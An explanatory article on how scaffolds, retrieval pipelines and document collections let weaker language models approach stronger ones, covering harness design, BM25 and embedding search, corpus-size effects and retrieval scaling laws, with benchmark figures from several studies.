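# Retrieval, Scaffolding and Weaker Language Models: What the Surrounding System Adds and Where the Risk Sits

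## What is the system around a language model, and what can it supply?

A language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. People seldom use one on its own. A chatbot that searches the web, a coding assistant that edits files and a legal tool that looks up statutes all put ordinary software around the model. That software selects the model's input, acts on its output and determines when the job ends. With enough of this help, a less capable model can sometimes beat a more capable one used alone. How often this happens, and by how much, matters to anyone paying for AI. It also matters for safety, because testing a model by itself may not reveal what it does inside a larger system.

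### The model on its own

A language model stores what it learned in training in its parameters, the numbers (usually billions of them) that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Any other information it uses has to fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at one time. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *GVS5H*, Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, on programming problems. It has 27 billion parameters and a window of 262,144 tokens, somewhat under 200,000 English words. It is also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it.

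A model that answers from its parameters alone is working closed-book. The term comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), which tested a model by giving it only a question. Such a model has no access to last week's court ruling or a hospital's patient records, and it can only write text.

Tools work around the second limit. A tool is any program, such as a search engine, calculator or booking system, that a model can trigger by writing a request in an agreed format. The model only writes the request. Other software has to detect it, run it and return the result.

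### The loop around the model

That other software is the scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) reduces it to three procedures, which can be written C, U and T.

- C builds the context. From everything the system has on record so far (the state, s), it selects the text that goes to the model.
- U executes the action that the model writes in reply, collects whatever comes back and updates the state.
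- T determines when to stop. As long as T(s) = 0, the loop runs again.

In symbols, a scaffold h is the triple (C, U, T), and an agent is the pair (m, h), where m is the model. Changing either m or h gives a different agent, so Wang and colleagues treat an agent's test score as a property of the pair and not of the model.

Suppose a patient asks a dental clinic's assistant to move their Thursday check-up to the first free morning next week. C puts together the clinic's instructions, the request, today's date and a description of two tools, one that reads the calendar and one that changes a booking. The model writes a request to read next week's calendar, and U runs it and adds the free slots to the state. T finds no final answer, so the loop repeats with the slots in the context. The model then writes a request to book Tuesday at nine. U checks that the slot is still free, books it and records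 the confirmation. On the third round, the model writes a short message to the patient, and T ends the job.

The model never accessed the calendar itself. The programmer could also have made the result wrong without changing the model. For example, if C leaves out today's date, the same parameters may well produce a booking for the wrong week.

The scaffold components listed by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues include terminal access, rules for compressing old text, pre-written guides to particular tasks, calls to other models and majority votes over repeated attempts. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) divide the scaffold into six parts: observation, context, control, action, stored state, and verification and governance. Some scaffolds let the model largely decide the order of work, while others run a workflow, a sequence of steps the designer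 wrote in advance.

This work began with question answering. The closed-book tests of early 2020 used models of up to about 11 billion parameters. A few months later, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, attached a much smaller model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. Their system, with 626 million trainable parameters, matched the reference answer on 44.5% of a standard set of questions, compared with 36.6% for the best 11-billion-parameter closed-book model. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, now refers to any system that finds relevant passages and gives them to the model before it answers. Tool-using systems such as ReAct and Toolformer followed around 2023. Guo and colleagues recount how SWE-agent, a system for fixing software bugs, then showed that redesigning the interface between model and computer could substantially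 improve results with the same model. By 2026 researchers were studying the scaffold itself. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models under five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, to measure how much the scaffold changes a model's score.

### Facts, procedure and checks

A scaffold can supply facts the model lacks, a procedure it does not follow on its own, and checks on its work. Distinguishing these helps explain why the same addition can greatly improve one model but barely help another.

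An early experiment by Lewis and colleagues is still the clearest demonstration that retrieved documents can supply facts to a model. They listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and built a document index from each date. When asked who held each post, their system was right about 70% of the time for the 2016 leaders with the 2016 index, and 68% for the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and year didn't match, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so the facts came almost entirely from the documents. Rewording the question would not have had this effect, because prompting can only draw out information already in the model.

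Knowing how to do a task is different from knowing facts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, uses a distinction from cognitive science between declarative memory, which holds facts and episodes, and procedural memory, which holds rules about what to do in a given situation. A new employee may know every fact in the company handbook and still not know how to close the monthly accounts.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much written procedures help an agent. The procedures came as "skills", which are folders of instructions for a class of task, sometimes with scripts or templates. Across 87 tasks and 18 pairings of model and scaffold, skills that people had selected raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics and operations research (9.7 points), which fits the idea that skills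 help most where training included little about the working methods.

Agents that wrote their own skills scored 8 to 12 points lower than agents with none. An audit of some of the runs found that many agents never opened the skill folders, so the result does not show that models cannot write useful procedures. The experiments also do not cleanly separate procedures from facts, since a good skill often names the right data source or warns about a unit of measurement. The researchers did not test whether irrelevant text of the same length would have changed the scores.

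A check compares the model's work with something outside the model. In the scaffold that Gao and colleagues built for programming problems, one copy of a model acts as manager and assigns tasks to fresh copies of itself. Whenever a copy produces a new program, the scaffold runs it on the problem's published examples, if it has them in a usable form. If the program fails, the job is not treated as done, even if the manager has judged that it is. A check catches only the kinds of error it tests for. For example, software that validates the format of a legal document will confirm that every element is in place but will miss a citation to the wrong statute.

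That last example comes from a study that partly separates the different kinds of help. In *A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap*, Bansal, Jindal and Wang (2026) converted 153 bills from the Idaho and New Jersey legislatures into a legal publisher's strict format. The format requires an official identifier for each citation, and a model can't work these out by reasoning because they are stored in an outside database. The team tested three Anthropic models alone, then as single agents with a full set of tools, including the database lookup, and then in a pipeline that split the same tools among specialised agents.

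Haiku 4.5, the weakest and cheapest of the three models, scored 0.024 out of 1 on identifiers when it worked alone and 0.103 with the lookup tool. In the pipeline, where one agent handled only citations, it scored 0.801. The stronger Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.282 to 0.881 with the tool alone. The tool gave both models access to the same facts, so Haiku's lower score came from lacking a reliable way to retrieve them. The pipeline also saved intermediate results and gave each agent a shorter context, and we can't tell from the experiment which of these changes raised Haiku's score.

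### What "outperforms" can mean

A weaker model, in the sense used here, is one that scores lower than another when both work alone. It may be smaller, older or cheaper. The claim that a weaker model outperforms a stronger one can rest on quite different comparisons:

- **Help on one side.** The weaker model has a system around it and the stronger model works alone. This tests whether a system can stand in for a better model.
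- **The same help on both sides.** Both models work inside the same system. This tests whether the gap between them survives.
- **Equal cost.** Each side gets the same budget. This tests where money is better spent.

The answers can differ within a single set of results. In the table below, the web-task figures come from *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) and the figures for reasoning over long inputs come from *LongHarness Bench* (2026). The bill-conversion score runs from 0 to 1 and excludes the citation scores given above.

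| Source and task | Weaker model alone | Weaker model in system | Stronger model alone | Stronger model in same system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, bill conversion | Haiku 4.5: 0.677 | 0.948 | Opus 4.6: 0.806 | 0.946 |
| Li and colleagues, tasks with skills | MiniMax M2.7: 18.1% | 34.9% | GLM 5.1: 32.7% | 58.4% |
| *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*, web tasks | Gemma 4 26B: 46.7% | 55.6% | Gemini: 71.1% | 81.1% |
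| *LongHarness Bench*, long inputs | GLM-5.3: 9.5% | 42.5% | GPT-5.6-sol: 60% | 68% |
| Gao and colleagues, programming | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next: 84.2% | 93.0% | Fable 5: 90.4% | not run |

MiniMax M2.7 with skills beat GLM 5.1 without them by about two points, but when both had the skills, GLM led by more than 23 points. In converting bills, by contrast, the system removed most of the difference between the models. Haiku with the pipeline beat Opus alone by a wide margin, and the two scored about the same when both used the pipeline. On web tasks and long inputs, the weaker model improved, in one case enormously, but still did worse than the stronger model working alone.

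A scaffold can be expensive to run because it may call its model dozens of times. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argued that evaluations of agents must control for cost, since otherwise researchers can top a leaderboard by building very expensive agents. The scaffold that Gao and colleagues used roughly tripled the cost on average, but using it with a cheaper model could still save money. At list prices, GPT-5.6-Luna with the scaffold scored 81.2% for $1.50 per run through the 100 problems, while the more expensive GPT-5.6-Terra scored 80.8% alone for $3.41.

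But a small model can still be expensive to run. Qwen3.8-27B writes at such length that a scaffolded run cost $47.82, not far below the $61.11 for Anthropic's Fable 5 working alone. The choice of scaffold can affect cost even more. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model completed the same software task under every scaffold tested, at costs that differed by a factor of 139. None of these comparisons is strictly an equal-cost test, which would fix the budget first and let the stronger model use a scaffold within it too.

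Headline claims that a weaker model can match or beat a stronger one usually come from comparisons that give only the weaker model extra help. *Three Roles, One Model* (2026), for instance, reports that an 8-billion-parameter model in a scaffold completed 8.9% of a set of app-based tasks, while a 33-billion-parameter model without one completed 7.1%. Expense is part of the reason for these uneven comparisons. Gao and colleagues never ran Fable 5 in their scaffold because it would have cost too much. The scaffold might well have improved its results, since Opus-5, another strong Anthropic model, rose from 88% to 95% in a single run with an earlier version.

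Buyers also have reason to care about this comparison. A firm that cannot afford the best model, or cannot send its data to an outside provider, wants to know whether a system it can run will perform as well. This is also the easiest comparison for the weaker model to win, because the stronger model is tested without a surrounding system.

The scaffolded model's lead may be smaller than it looks. Gao and colleagues report in their abstract that the cheaper Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 93.0% with a scaffold and Fable 5 scored 90.4% without one, but the difference was not statistically significant in their own problem-by-problem test (p = 0.56). Six of Fable 5's 500 attempts were also safety refusals, which counted as wrong answers. The result is good evidence that a model and scaffold costing about a tenth as much can match Fable 5 alone on hard programming problems, but not that Qwen would keep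 up if Fable 5 had the scaffold too.

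## How does retrieval put outside knowledge into a model's answer?

A company's files can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, far more than fits in a model's context window. Retrieval software narrows them down to a few passages in a series of steps, any of which can leave out the fact the user needs.

Suppose an employee of an online shop asks the company's assistant, "What is the refund limit for Kestrel orders?" Kestrel is one of the shop's brands, and the answer is in a policy document somewhere in the files.

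### Splitting and indexing the documents

The software first converts every file to plain text. Scans, tables and multi-column pages can come out garbled, and no later step can find a number that the conversion dropped. *Retrieval or Representation?* tested how much this matters for multilingual and visually complex documents by varying the transcription and preprocessing while keeping the search method fixed. Most of the improvement in benchmark scores came from better text rather than better search.

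Next, the software splits each document into chunks, usually of a few hundred words. A split can separate a fact from the context needed to understand it. If the heading "Kestrel orders" falls in one chunk and the sentence "The limit is £200 per customer" in the next, a search for Kestrel may well miss the limit.

Some methods split a document where the topic changes, and others have a language model write a little background for each chunk. *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on two document collections. The methods that needed more computation rarely beat splitting every 512 tokens. Adding the document's title to each chunk took little computation and did well in many settings.

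*A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) found instead that splitting by content clearly beat splitting by length. The disagreement may come from the baseline. The paper's fixed-length method counted characters, and its top result was relevant only 2–3% of the time, so almost any alternative would have looked good by comparison.

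Chunks can also be too small. *Retrieval Granularity as Evidence Design in Small-Model RAG Question Answering* (Ke, Yang and Xu, 2026) used 7,405 questions that each need facts from more than one place. Keyword search over single sentences recovered 78% of the supporting facts, compared with 96% for a mixed search over 256-token chunks. The two set-ups differed in search method as well as chunk size, but sentence chunks did especially badly when a question needed three or more facts.

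The software then builds an index so it doesn't have to read the whole corpus for every question. For keyword search this is an inverted index, which lists the chunks that contain each word, much like the index of a book. The index reflects the documents as they were when it was built, so if the shop raises its refund limit and nobody re-indexes the policy, the assistant will keep giving the old figure.

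### Keyword search

The usual formula for keyword search is BM25, which dates from the 1990s. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive it from a model of how likely a document is to be relevant. For a question Q and a chunk D, it adds up a score for every word t of the question that appears in the chunk:

score(D, Q) = Σ idf(t) × f / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / L_avg))

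idf(t) = ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Here f is the number of times t appears in the chunk, L is the chunk's length and L_avg is the average chunk length. The corpus has N chunks, and n of them contain t. The designer sets the constants k₁ and b.

The factor idf, short for inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. In a corpus of 10,000 chunks, if "refund" appears in 1,000 chunks and "Kestrel" in 9, "refund" gets a weight of about 2.2 and "Kestrel" about 7.0. A word found in more than half the chunks would get a negative weight, so Stanford NLP's textbook page *Okapi BM25* suggests a minimum of zero.

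The other factor increases with each repetition of a word, but by less each time. With k₁ = 1.5 and a chunk of average length, one mention counts for 0.40, two for 0.57 and ten for 0.87, and the factor never reaches 1. So a single "Kestrel" adds 2.8 to a chunk's score, while ten uses of "refund" add only 1.9. The constant b sets how heavily the formula penalises long chunks, which contain more words of every kind. With b = 0.75, one mention in a chunk of twice the average length counts for 0.28 instead of 0.40. Robertson and Zaragoza report that k₁ between 1.2 and 2 and b between 0.5 and 0.8 work reasonably well in many circumstances.

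BM25 takes little computation because a chunk with none of the question's words scores zero, so the software can skip it. But it matches only words. If the policy says "maximum reimbursement" where the employee wrote "refund limit", those words add nothing to the chunk's score.

### Search by meaning

Embedding search, or dense retrieval, can catch such cases. A separate model called an encoder turns each chunk into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. It is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that are close together. The software turns the question into a vector too, then returns the chunks whose vectors have the largest inner product with it. To compute an inner product, the software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results.

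Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, showed that keyword and embedding search fail in different ways. They wrote 50,000 short descriptions of what people like and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with two correct documents. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their top 100 results, while BM25, a keyword method, came close to a perfect score. The team then replaced the liked items with synonyms in a 46-document version of the test. BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for one of the embedding models.

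Part of the difficulty with embeddings is mathematical, since one vector per document allows only so many different sets of top results. Suppose a system must be able to return any possible set of k documents, with every correct document scoring at least 2γ above the rest. If there are M such sets, Weller and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions d, meaning the length of each vector, must satisfy

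d ≥ ln M / ln(1 + 1/γ).

By this bound, vectors need at least 3,296 dimensions to retrieve every possible set of 1,000 documents from a million when γ = 0.1. Many search systems use fewer than 1,000 dimensions. The bound doesn't explain every failure, because twelve dimensions are enough for the 46-document version and models with far longer vectors still couldn't solve it.

Retrieval loses further accuracy when a collection is so large that its vectors must be compressed to fit in memory. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) indexed 1.9 billion passages, whose vectors would fill about 5.4 terabytes, and compressed the vectors to 456 gigabytes. To make up for the lost accuracy, they took a larger set of candidates from the compressed index and rescored them with full vectors from a stronger encoder. On MMLU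 Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, this raised retrieval's relative gain from 26% to 33%.

Which method works better also depends on how closely the question's wording resembles the documents. In *Practical Code RAG at Scale*, BM25 worked best for finding code that resembles other code, where the same names recur. Embeddings were better at finding code from a plain-language description, but took about 100 times as long.

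### Combining and reranking the results

Many systems run both searches and merge the lists. One common method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives a chunk 1/(60 + rank) points from each list and adds them up. A chunk ranked fifth in both lists gets 0.031, and one ranked first in one list but missing from the other gets 0.016, so the method favours chunks that both searches found.

Merging results from embedding search and BM25 doesn't always help. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, searched a sample of Wikipedia and checked whether the top five passages contained the answer. They did for 16.3% of questions with embedding search, 10.5% with BM25 and 14.9% with the merged list. BM25 had pushed some good passages down the merged list.

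A reranker then reads the question and the candidate passages together and rescores the passages, which can pick up relations that separately computed vectors miss. When Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions at once, it matched every question correctly, whereas the best embedding model found fewer than 60% of the correct documents in its top two results. Reading every document for every question would take far too much computation in a large corpus, so rerankers usually receive only a shortlist and can't recover a document, such as the Kestrel policy, that was left off it.

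### Assembling the context and writing the answer

The software then chooses how many chunks to pass to the model and in what order. Lyu and colleagues put the most relevant chunk last, next to the question.

Passing on too few chunks leaves out evidence. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave their model the top five chunks from a small collection of company documents. BM25's five included at least one relevant chunk for 94.7% of the answerable questions, but all the relevant chunks for only 56.4%. Too many chunks can also make answers worse. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani, 2026) found that the quality of an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model's answers dropped once the context exceeded about 2,500 tokens.

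Finally, the model writes the answer, often under an instruction to use only the supplied text and to state when that text isn't enough. The model can still fail to use a passage that contains the answer, and the supplied text can lead it to a wrong answer when it would have been right without retrieval. That text may also include passages planted by an attacker.

Pandey measured both problems with oracle retrieval, a test condition in which the supplied passage is guaranteed to contain the answer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had got wrong without a passage, and it got wrong 41.6% of the questions it had previously got right. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the model was older and compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and the scoring accepted only exact matches. Giving credit for wordy or partial answers would raise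 the 14.6% to about 21%.

Retrieval can help or hurt the same model, depending on the set-up. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 24.0% to 17.5% when Pandey added passages from embedding search over about 2% of Wikipedia. The searches seldom found the answer, so the model was mostly reading distracting passages. With the 380-billion-word collection that Lyu and colleagues built, the model's score on MMLU Pro rose from 39.8% to 53.1%. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but the size of the collection probably explains part of the difference.

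### Letting the model run the search

The pipeline described so far searches once, using the question as the user typed it. In agentic search, the model writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. If the Kestrel policy says that limits are in Schedule B, the model can search for Schedule B next, which a pipeline that searches only once can't do.

The agent that Wang and colleagues tested browsed the company's folders without an index, using three tools. One listed the contents of a folder, another returned up to 30 files containing an exact phrase, and the third opened the first 8,000 characters of a file. The agent could make up to 80 model calls per question.

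This way of searching also has drawbacks. A common phrase may occur in thousands of files, and the tool returns only 30, without ranking them by relevance. The agent may also open the wrong folder early on and use up its calls there. Wang and colleagues found that when the corpus doesn't contain the answer, repeated searching could lead the agent to commit to an unsupported answer, where a single-search system would decline to answer.

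### How corpus size changes the best method

Wang and colleagues tested how each method performs as a corpus grows, using 500 questions about the synthetic files of a fictional company. They built 28 collections, ranging from 1,144 to 511,959 documents, each containing all of the previous one and about 25% larger. The smallest held every document needed to answer the questions, along with 326 "traps" that covered the right topic but gave a wrong version, date or decision. The larger collections added only background documents.

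All the methods used the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, to write the answers. An answer scored zero if a judging model found it didn't match the reference answer. Otherwise, its score was the share of the required facts it contained. The team didn't run every method at every size. The table shows average scores, in percent, at five of the sizes.

| Documents | Tokens in corpus | BM25 | File-browsing agent | Embedding search |
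|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 1.7 million | 74.7 | 77.4 | 58.1 |
| 6,980 | 8.5 million | 70.1 | 69.9 | 51.0 |
| 21,614 | 25.6 million | 64.9 | 62.6 | 44.2 |
| 131,876 | 154.7 million | 55.2 | 50.9 | 36.0 |
| 511,959 | 600.8 million | 50.5 | 30.7 | 29.9 |

The agent led on the smallest collections, but its margin over BM25 was within the statistical uncertainty, and it used 39 times as many tokens per question (226,000 against 5,800). The two were level at 8.5 million corpus tokens, and BM25 overtook the agent at roughly 10 million. At full size, BM25 led by almost 20 points. The agent was then running out of calls on 31% of questions, though its accuracy had also fallen on the rest.

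The agent's weakness was in finding documents. In a follow-up with 150 of the questions, the file-browsing agent found at least one relevant document for only 39.0% of them at full size, compared with 71.6% for BM25. When each method did find one, the agent scored higher, at 85.9 compared with 73.8 for BM25. With BM25 as its search tool, the agent scored 69.4, compared with 54.8 for BM25 alone and 36.9 for the file-browsing agent, and it used about a ninth of the file-browsing agent's tokens.

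I wouldn't read the crossover as a general law, because several features of the test favour keyword search. Company questions tend to contain distinctive names, and the traps resemble the right documents in meaning, which misleads embeddings. The embedding model was also small, with 0.6 billion parameters. When the team reworded a sample of the questions at the smallest size, the agent's lead over BM25 grew to more than nine points.

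The agent's software matters too. With the same model and files, a file-browsing agent built on the Codex scaffold scored 43.9 on the smallest collection, while the team's own agent scored 86.3. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) compared exact-text and embedding search over records of past conversations. Embedding search was often stronger when there were few records, but the point where exact-text search overtook it depended on the scaffold and the model as well as the size of the collection.

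### A formula for the whole system

A simple formula shows how these gains and losses combine. It is a simplification made for this explanation:

accuracy = K·r + (1 − K)·C·U

K is the share of questions the model can answer closed-book, and r is the share of those answers that stay correct when the software adds passages to the context. Among the remaining questions, coverage (C) is the share for which the retrieved passages contain the answer, and utilisation (U) is the share of those covered questions for which the model uses the passages to answer correctly. Splitting, indexing, searching and reranking all affect C, while r and U depend on what the model does with the text.

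In a hypothetical example, a small model answers 25% of questions correctly without retrieval and a large one answers 45%. Both then use the same retrieval, with C = 0.7, U = 0.6 and r = 0.95.

- **Small model with retrieval:** 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.55
- **Large model alone:** 0.45
- **Large model with retrieval:** 0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.66

The small model with retrieval scores about ten points higher than the large model alone, but about eleven points lower than the large model with retrieval. In general, retrieval multiplies the gap between the models by r − C·U, which is 0.53 here. The gap would close completely only if the system answered unfamiliar questions as reliably as it preserved familiar answers. With the other values unchanged, the small model with retrieval loses its lead over the large model alone once coverage, C, drops below about 0.47.

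Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Less LLM, More Documents*, measured close counterparts of K, C and U. They found that U stayed roughly constant as the corpus grew, so larger collections helped mainly by raising C. Their coverage figure counts any passage that contains the answer's wording, even if the passage doesn't support the answer. The formula also gives both models the same r and U, which favours the small model if that model is worse at using retrieved passages, and it leaves out lucky guesses on questions where retrieval found nothing.

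Retrieval can lower accuracy when r and U are low. With ordinary embedding search, the 7-billion-parameter model that Pandey tested had K = 0.185 and r = 0.488, and it correctly answered 8% of the questions it didn't already know, so C·U = 0.08. The formula gives an accuracy of about 0.16, below the 0.185 the model scored without documents.

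## How much model size can a document collection replace?

Published estimates of how much model size a document collection can replace range from a factor of fifty to none. Much of the spread comes from whether the larger model also had documents and whether the questions required facts or reasoning.

### The first large collections

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) describes RETRO, a language model with a search step built into its design. On some datasets, RETRO matched ordinary models with ten times as many parameters, and the search step helped models of up to at least 7 billion parameters. A modest part of the gain came from test text that had leaked into the data.

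Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) trained Atlas, a retrieval model, on only 64 examples from Natural Questions, a set of real questions that people typed into Google. Atlas got more than 42% of the test questions right, 3% better than a model with 540 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Atlas.

The larger models in these comparisons had no documents to search. RETRO and Atlas were also trained to work with retrieved text, so the results combine the effects of the documents and the special training. Most system builders today attach a search engine to a model that someone else trained.

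### A trillion tokens for an ordinary model

Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, tested that more common arrangement. Their collection, MassiveDS, holds 1.4 trillion tokens from eight domains, though more than four fifths of it is general web text. An embedding search gave the model the three best passages for each question. RETRO's builders had a slightly larger database, but they used it only to predict text and switched to a small Wikipedia collection for answering questions.

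On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, Llama-2 7B with retrieval beat both Llama-2 13B and the newer Llama-3 8B without retrieval. It needed fewer than 100 billion tokens of documents. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, scores rose steadily as the collection grew, but the smaller model never overtook the larger one. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, adding documents had mixed effects, and the smaller model again did not overtake the larger one.

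Shao and colleagues suspect that these exams depend more on reasoning than on recall, and that MassiveDS lacks much of the relevant material. Only 6.5 billion of its tokens come from biomedical articles.

Indexing a text for retrieval takes less computation than training a language model on it. A small encoder reads the text once to index it, whereas training takes a forward and a backward pass through a much larger network. Shao and colleagues found that models with retrieval outperformed models without it for the same training computation.

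According to Lyu and colleagues, MassiveDS needs more than 12 terabytes of RAM to answer without delays of several minutes, unless the operator spreads it over many machines. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama-2 13B needs only about 12 gigabytes more memory than the 7B model. So replacing those 6 billion parameters with documents saves memory only if the index sits on disk or many users share it.

### Trading documents against parameters

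In the Llama comparison, only the smaller model received documents. Ning and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave documents to both a smaller and a larger model, and measured how many more the smaller one needed to match the larger one.

They divided about 264 million English web pages at random into 12 shards of roughly 22 million each. They paired every corpus size, from one shard to all 12, with each of five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They kept the search, the prompt and the amount of text passed to the model (eight chunks) the same. They took the test questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, whose questions came from Google's search suggestions.

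The team scored answers in two ways. Exact match counts an answer only if it equals a reference answer after minor clean-up, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words. These are the F1 scores on Natural Questions:

| Model | 1 shard | 2 shards | 4 shards | 8 shards | 12 shards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 25.4 | 29.9 | 32.7 | 34.7 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 33.4 | 38.9 | 41.1 | 42.1 | 43.1 |
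| Qwen3 4B | 40.3 | 44.2 | 46.3 | 46.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4 | 45.6 | 48.2 | 48.0 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 44.3 | 47.0 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 50.4 |

The 4B model with two shards beats the 8B model with one, and with four shards it beats the 14B model with one. But when both models searched the same corpus, the larger of each neighbouring pair had the higher F1 at every corpus size on all three question sets. A firm that already owns a large collection can give it to either model, so the relevant comparison for that firm is down a column, between models searching the same corpus.

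Ning and colleagues summarise the trade-off with a catch-up threshold, n*, which is the smallest number of shards at which the smaller model scores at least as well as the larger model does with one shard. They calculate it separately for F1 and exact match and report the lower figure. The table below gives their figure first. The figure in brackets, calculated from their published scores, is the number of shards at which the smaller model has caught up on both measures.

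| Smaller → larger model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B → 1.7B | 6 (7) | 10 (11) | 9 (never) |
| 1.7B → 4B | 3 (3) | 7 (9) | 4 (never) |
| 4B → 8B | 2 (2) | 2 (2) | 3 (never) |
| 8B → 14B | 2 (2) | 2 (2) | 1 (2) |

Choosing the better measure makes little difference on Natural Questions but a lot on WebQuestions. On WebQuestions, the 0.6B model passes the 1.7B model on exact match at nine shards, by 18.09 to 18.01, but is behind again at 11, and it never catches up on F1. Some of the other misses are tiny, though, with the 4B model coming within 0.04 points of the 8B model's exact-match score. The 1 in the last row means the 8B model was already level with the 14B model when both had one shard, so it is no evidence of what extra documents add.

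For models between 4 and 14 billion parameters, doubling the corpus helped about as much as moving up one model size on two of the three question sets. Models below 2 billion parameters needed six to ten times as many documents to match the next size up.

As the previous section noted, larger collections helped mainly by raising coverage, while utilisation stayed roughly constant. Utilisation is the share of questions a model got wrong without documents that it got right with them, divided by coverage.

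Most of the benefit came from the first shard, which allowed the models to answer 16% to 21% of the questions they had missed without documents. The second shard added only 3% to 4%, and after about five or six, further gains were hard to tell from noise. The order of the shards affected the scores, because the earlier ones seem to contain slightly better pages, but reversing the order left the catch-up thresholds much the same.

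### A scaling law with three quantities

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from the resources its developers put in. The usual laws have two inputs, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, added the number of tokens available for retrieval, R. They trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch on up to 100 billion tokens and gave them collections of different sizes from the same source. Their law is

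L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C · (N/10⁹)^(−δ) · ((D/N)/10)^(−ζ) · log(1 + η · R/10⁹)

L is the loss, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer. P is the loss without retrieval, which falls as N and D rise, and everything after the minus sign is the improvement from documents. The researchers fitted the constants C, δ, ζ and η separately for each of nine benchmarks. If δ is positive, smaller models gain more from retrieval, and if ζ is positive, models with less training per parameter gain more. Both were positive on seven of the nine. The law's predictions were off by 6.3% on average for combinations of N and D left out of the fit.

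In the median case, a collection with one token of documents per model parameter (R = N) gave 91% of the largest measured gain. The collections went up to 20 tokens per parameter, but most of the extra text added little. This seems to contradict Shao and colleagues, who saw no obvious saturation up to 1.4 trillion tokens.

The shape of the curve resolves most of the contradiction. Singh and colleagues found that the gain grows roughly with the logarithm of R. Shao and colleagues plotted their results against collection size on a logarithmic axis, where such a curve is a straight line that never flattens. Measured from zero documents, though, most of the gain comes early.

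The fits pushed η up to the limit the researchers had set, 10⁶. With that value and a model of a billion parameters, the logarithm in the formula equals 13.8 at a billion tokens, 16.8 at 20 billion and 21.1 at 1.4 trillion. The first billion tokens therefore provide 82% of the gain available at 20 billion, but growing the collection from 20 billion to 1.4 trillion tokens, the size of MassiveDS, still adds more than growing it from 1 billion to 20 billion. These numbers are only illustrative, because the data didn't determine η and 1.4 trillion is far outside the tested range.

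The studies also covered different ranges of collection size relative to model size. One token per parameter for Llama-2 7B would be 7 billion tokens, half a percent of MassiveDS. The 91% refers to the probability of the correct answer, which can change while the model still picks the same answer. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the smaller models gained more in probability, but the larger ones gained more in accuracy.

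Ning and colleagues, however, found that each doubling of the corpus added less than the one before, so gains flattened faster than a logarithm predicts. For the 4B model on Natural Questions, successive doublings raised F1 by 3.9, 2.2 and 0.6 points. Their collection came from a single web crawl, while MassiveDS also includes books, papers and encyclopedias, and that variety may have kept later additions useful.

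Singh and colleagues also tested a collection containing only text the model had already trained on. For models between 728 million and 3 billion parameters, this collection provided 72% to 92% of the gain from new text. A small model seems to lose or blur much of its training text, and looking the text up again recovers some of it. This fits the idea that documents replace the part of a model's size that serves as memory.

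### Exams that need reasoning

The results on MMLU and MedQA suggested that documents do little for reasoning. Lyu and colleagues thought this was partly because of what the collections contained. To build CompactDS, the 380-billion-word collection from the previous section, they filtered one large web crawl from 894 billion words to 172 billion, then added mathematics pages, academic papers, books and educational texts. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent.

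| Benchmark | No documents | Wikipedia only | CompactDS, ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, science and engineering | 60.2 | 61.6 | 66.8 |
| MMLU Pro | 39.8 | 43.0 | 53.1 |
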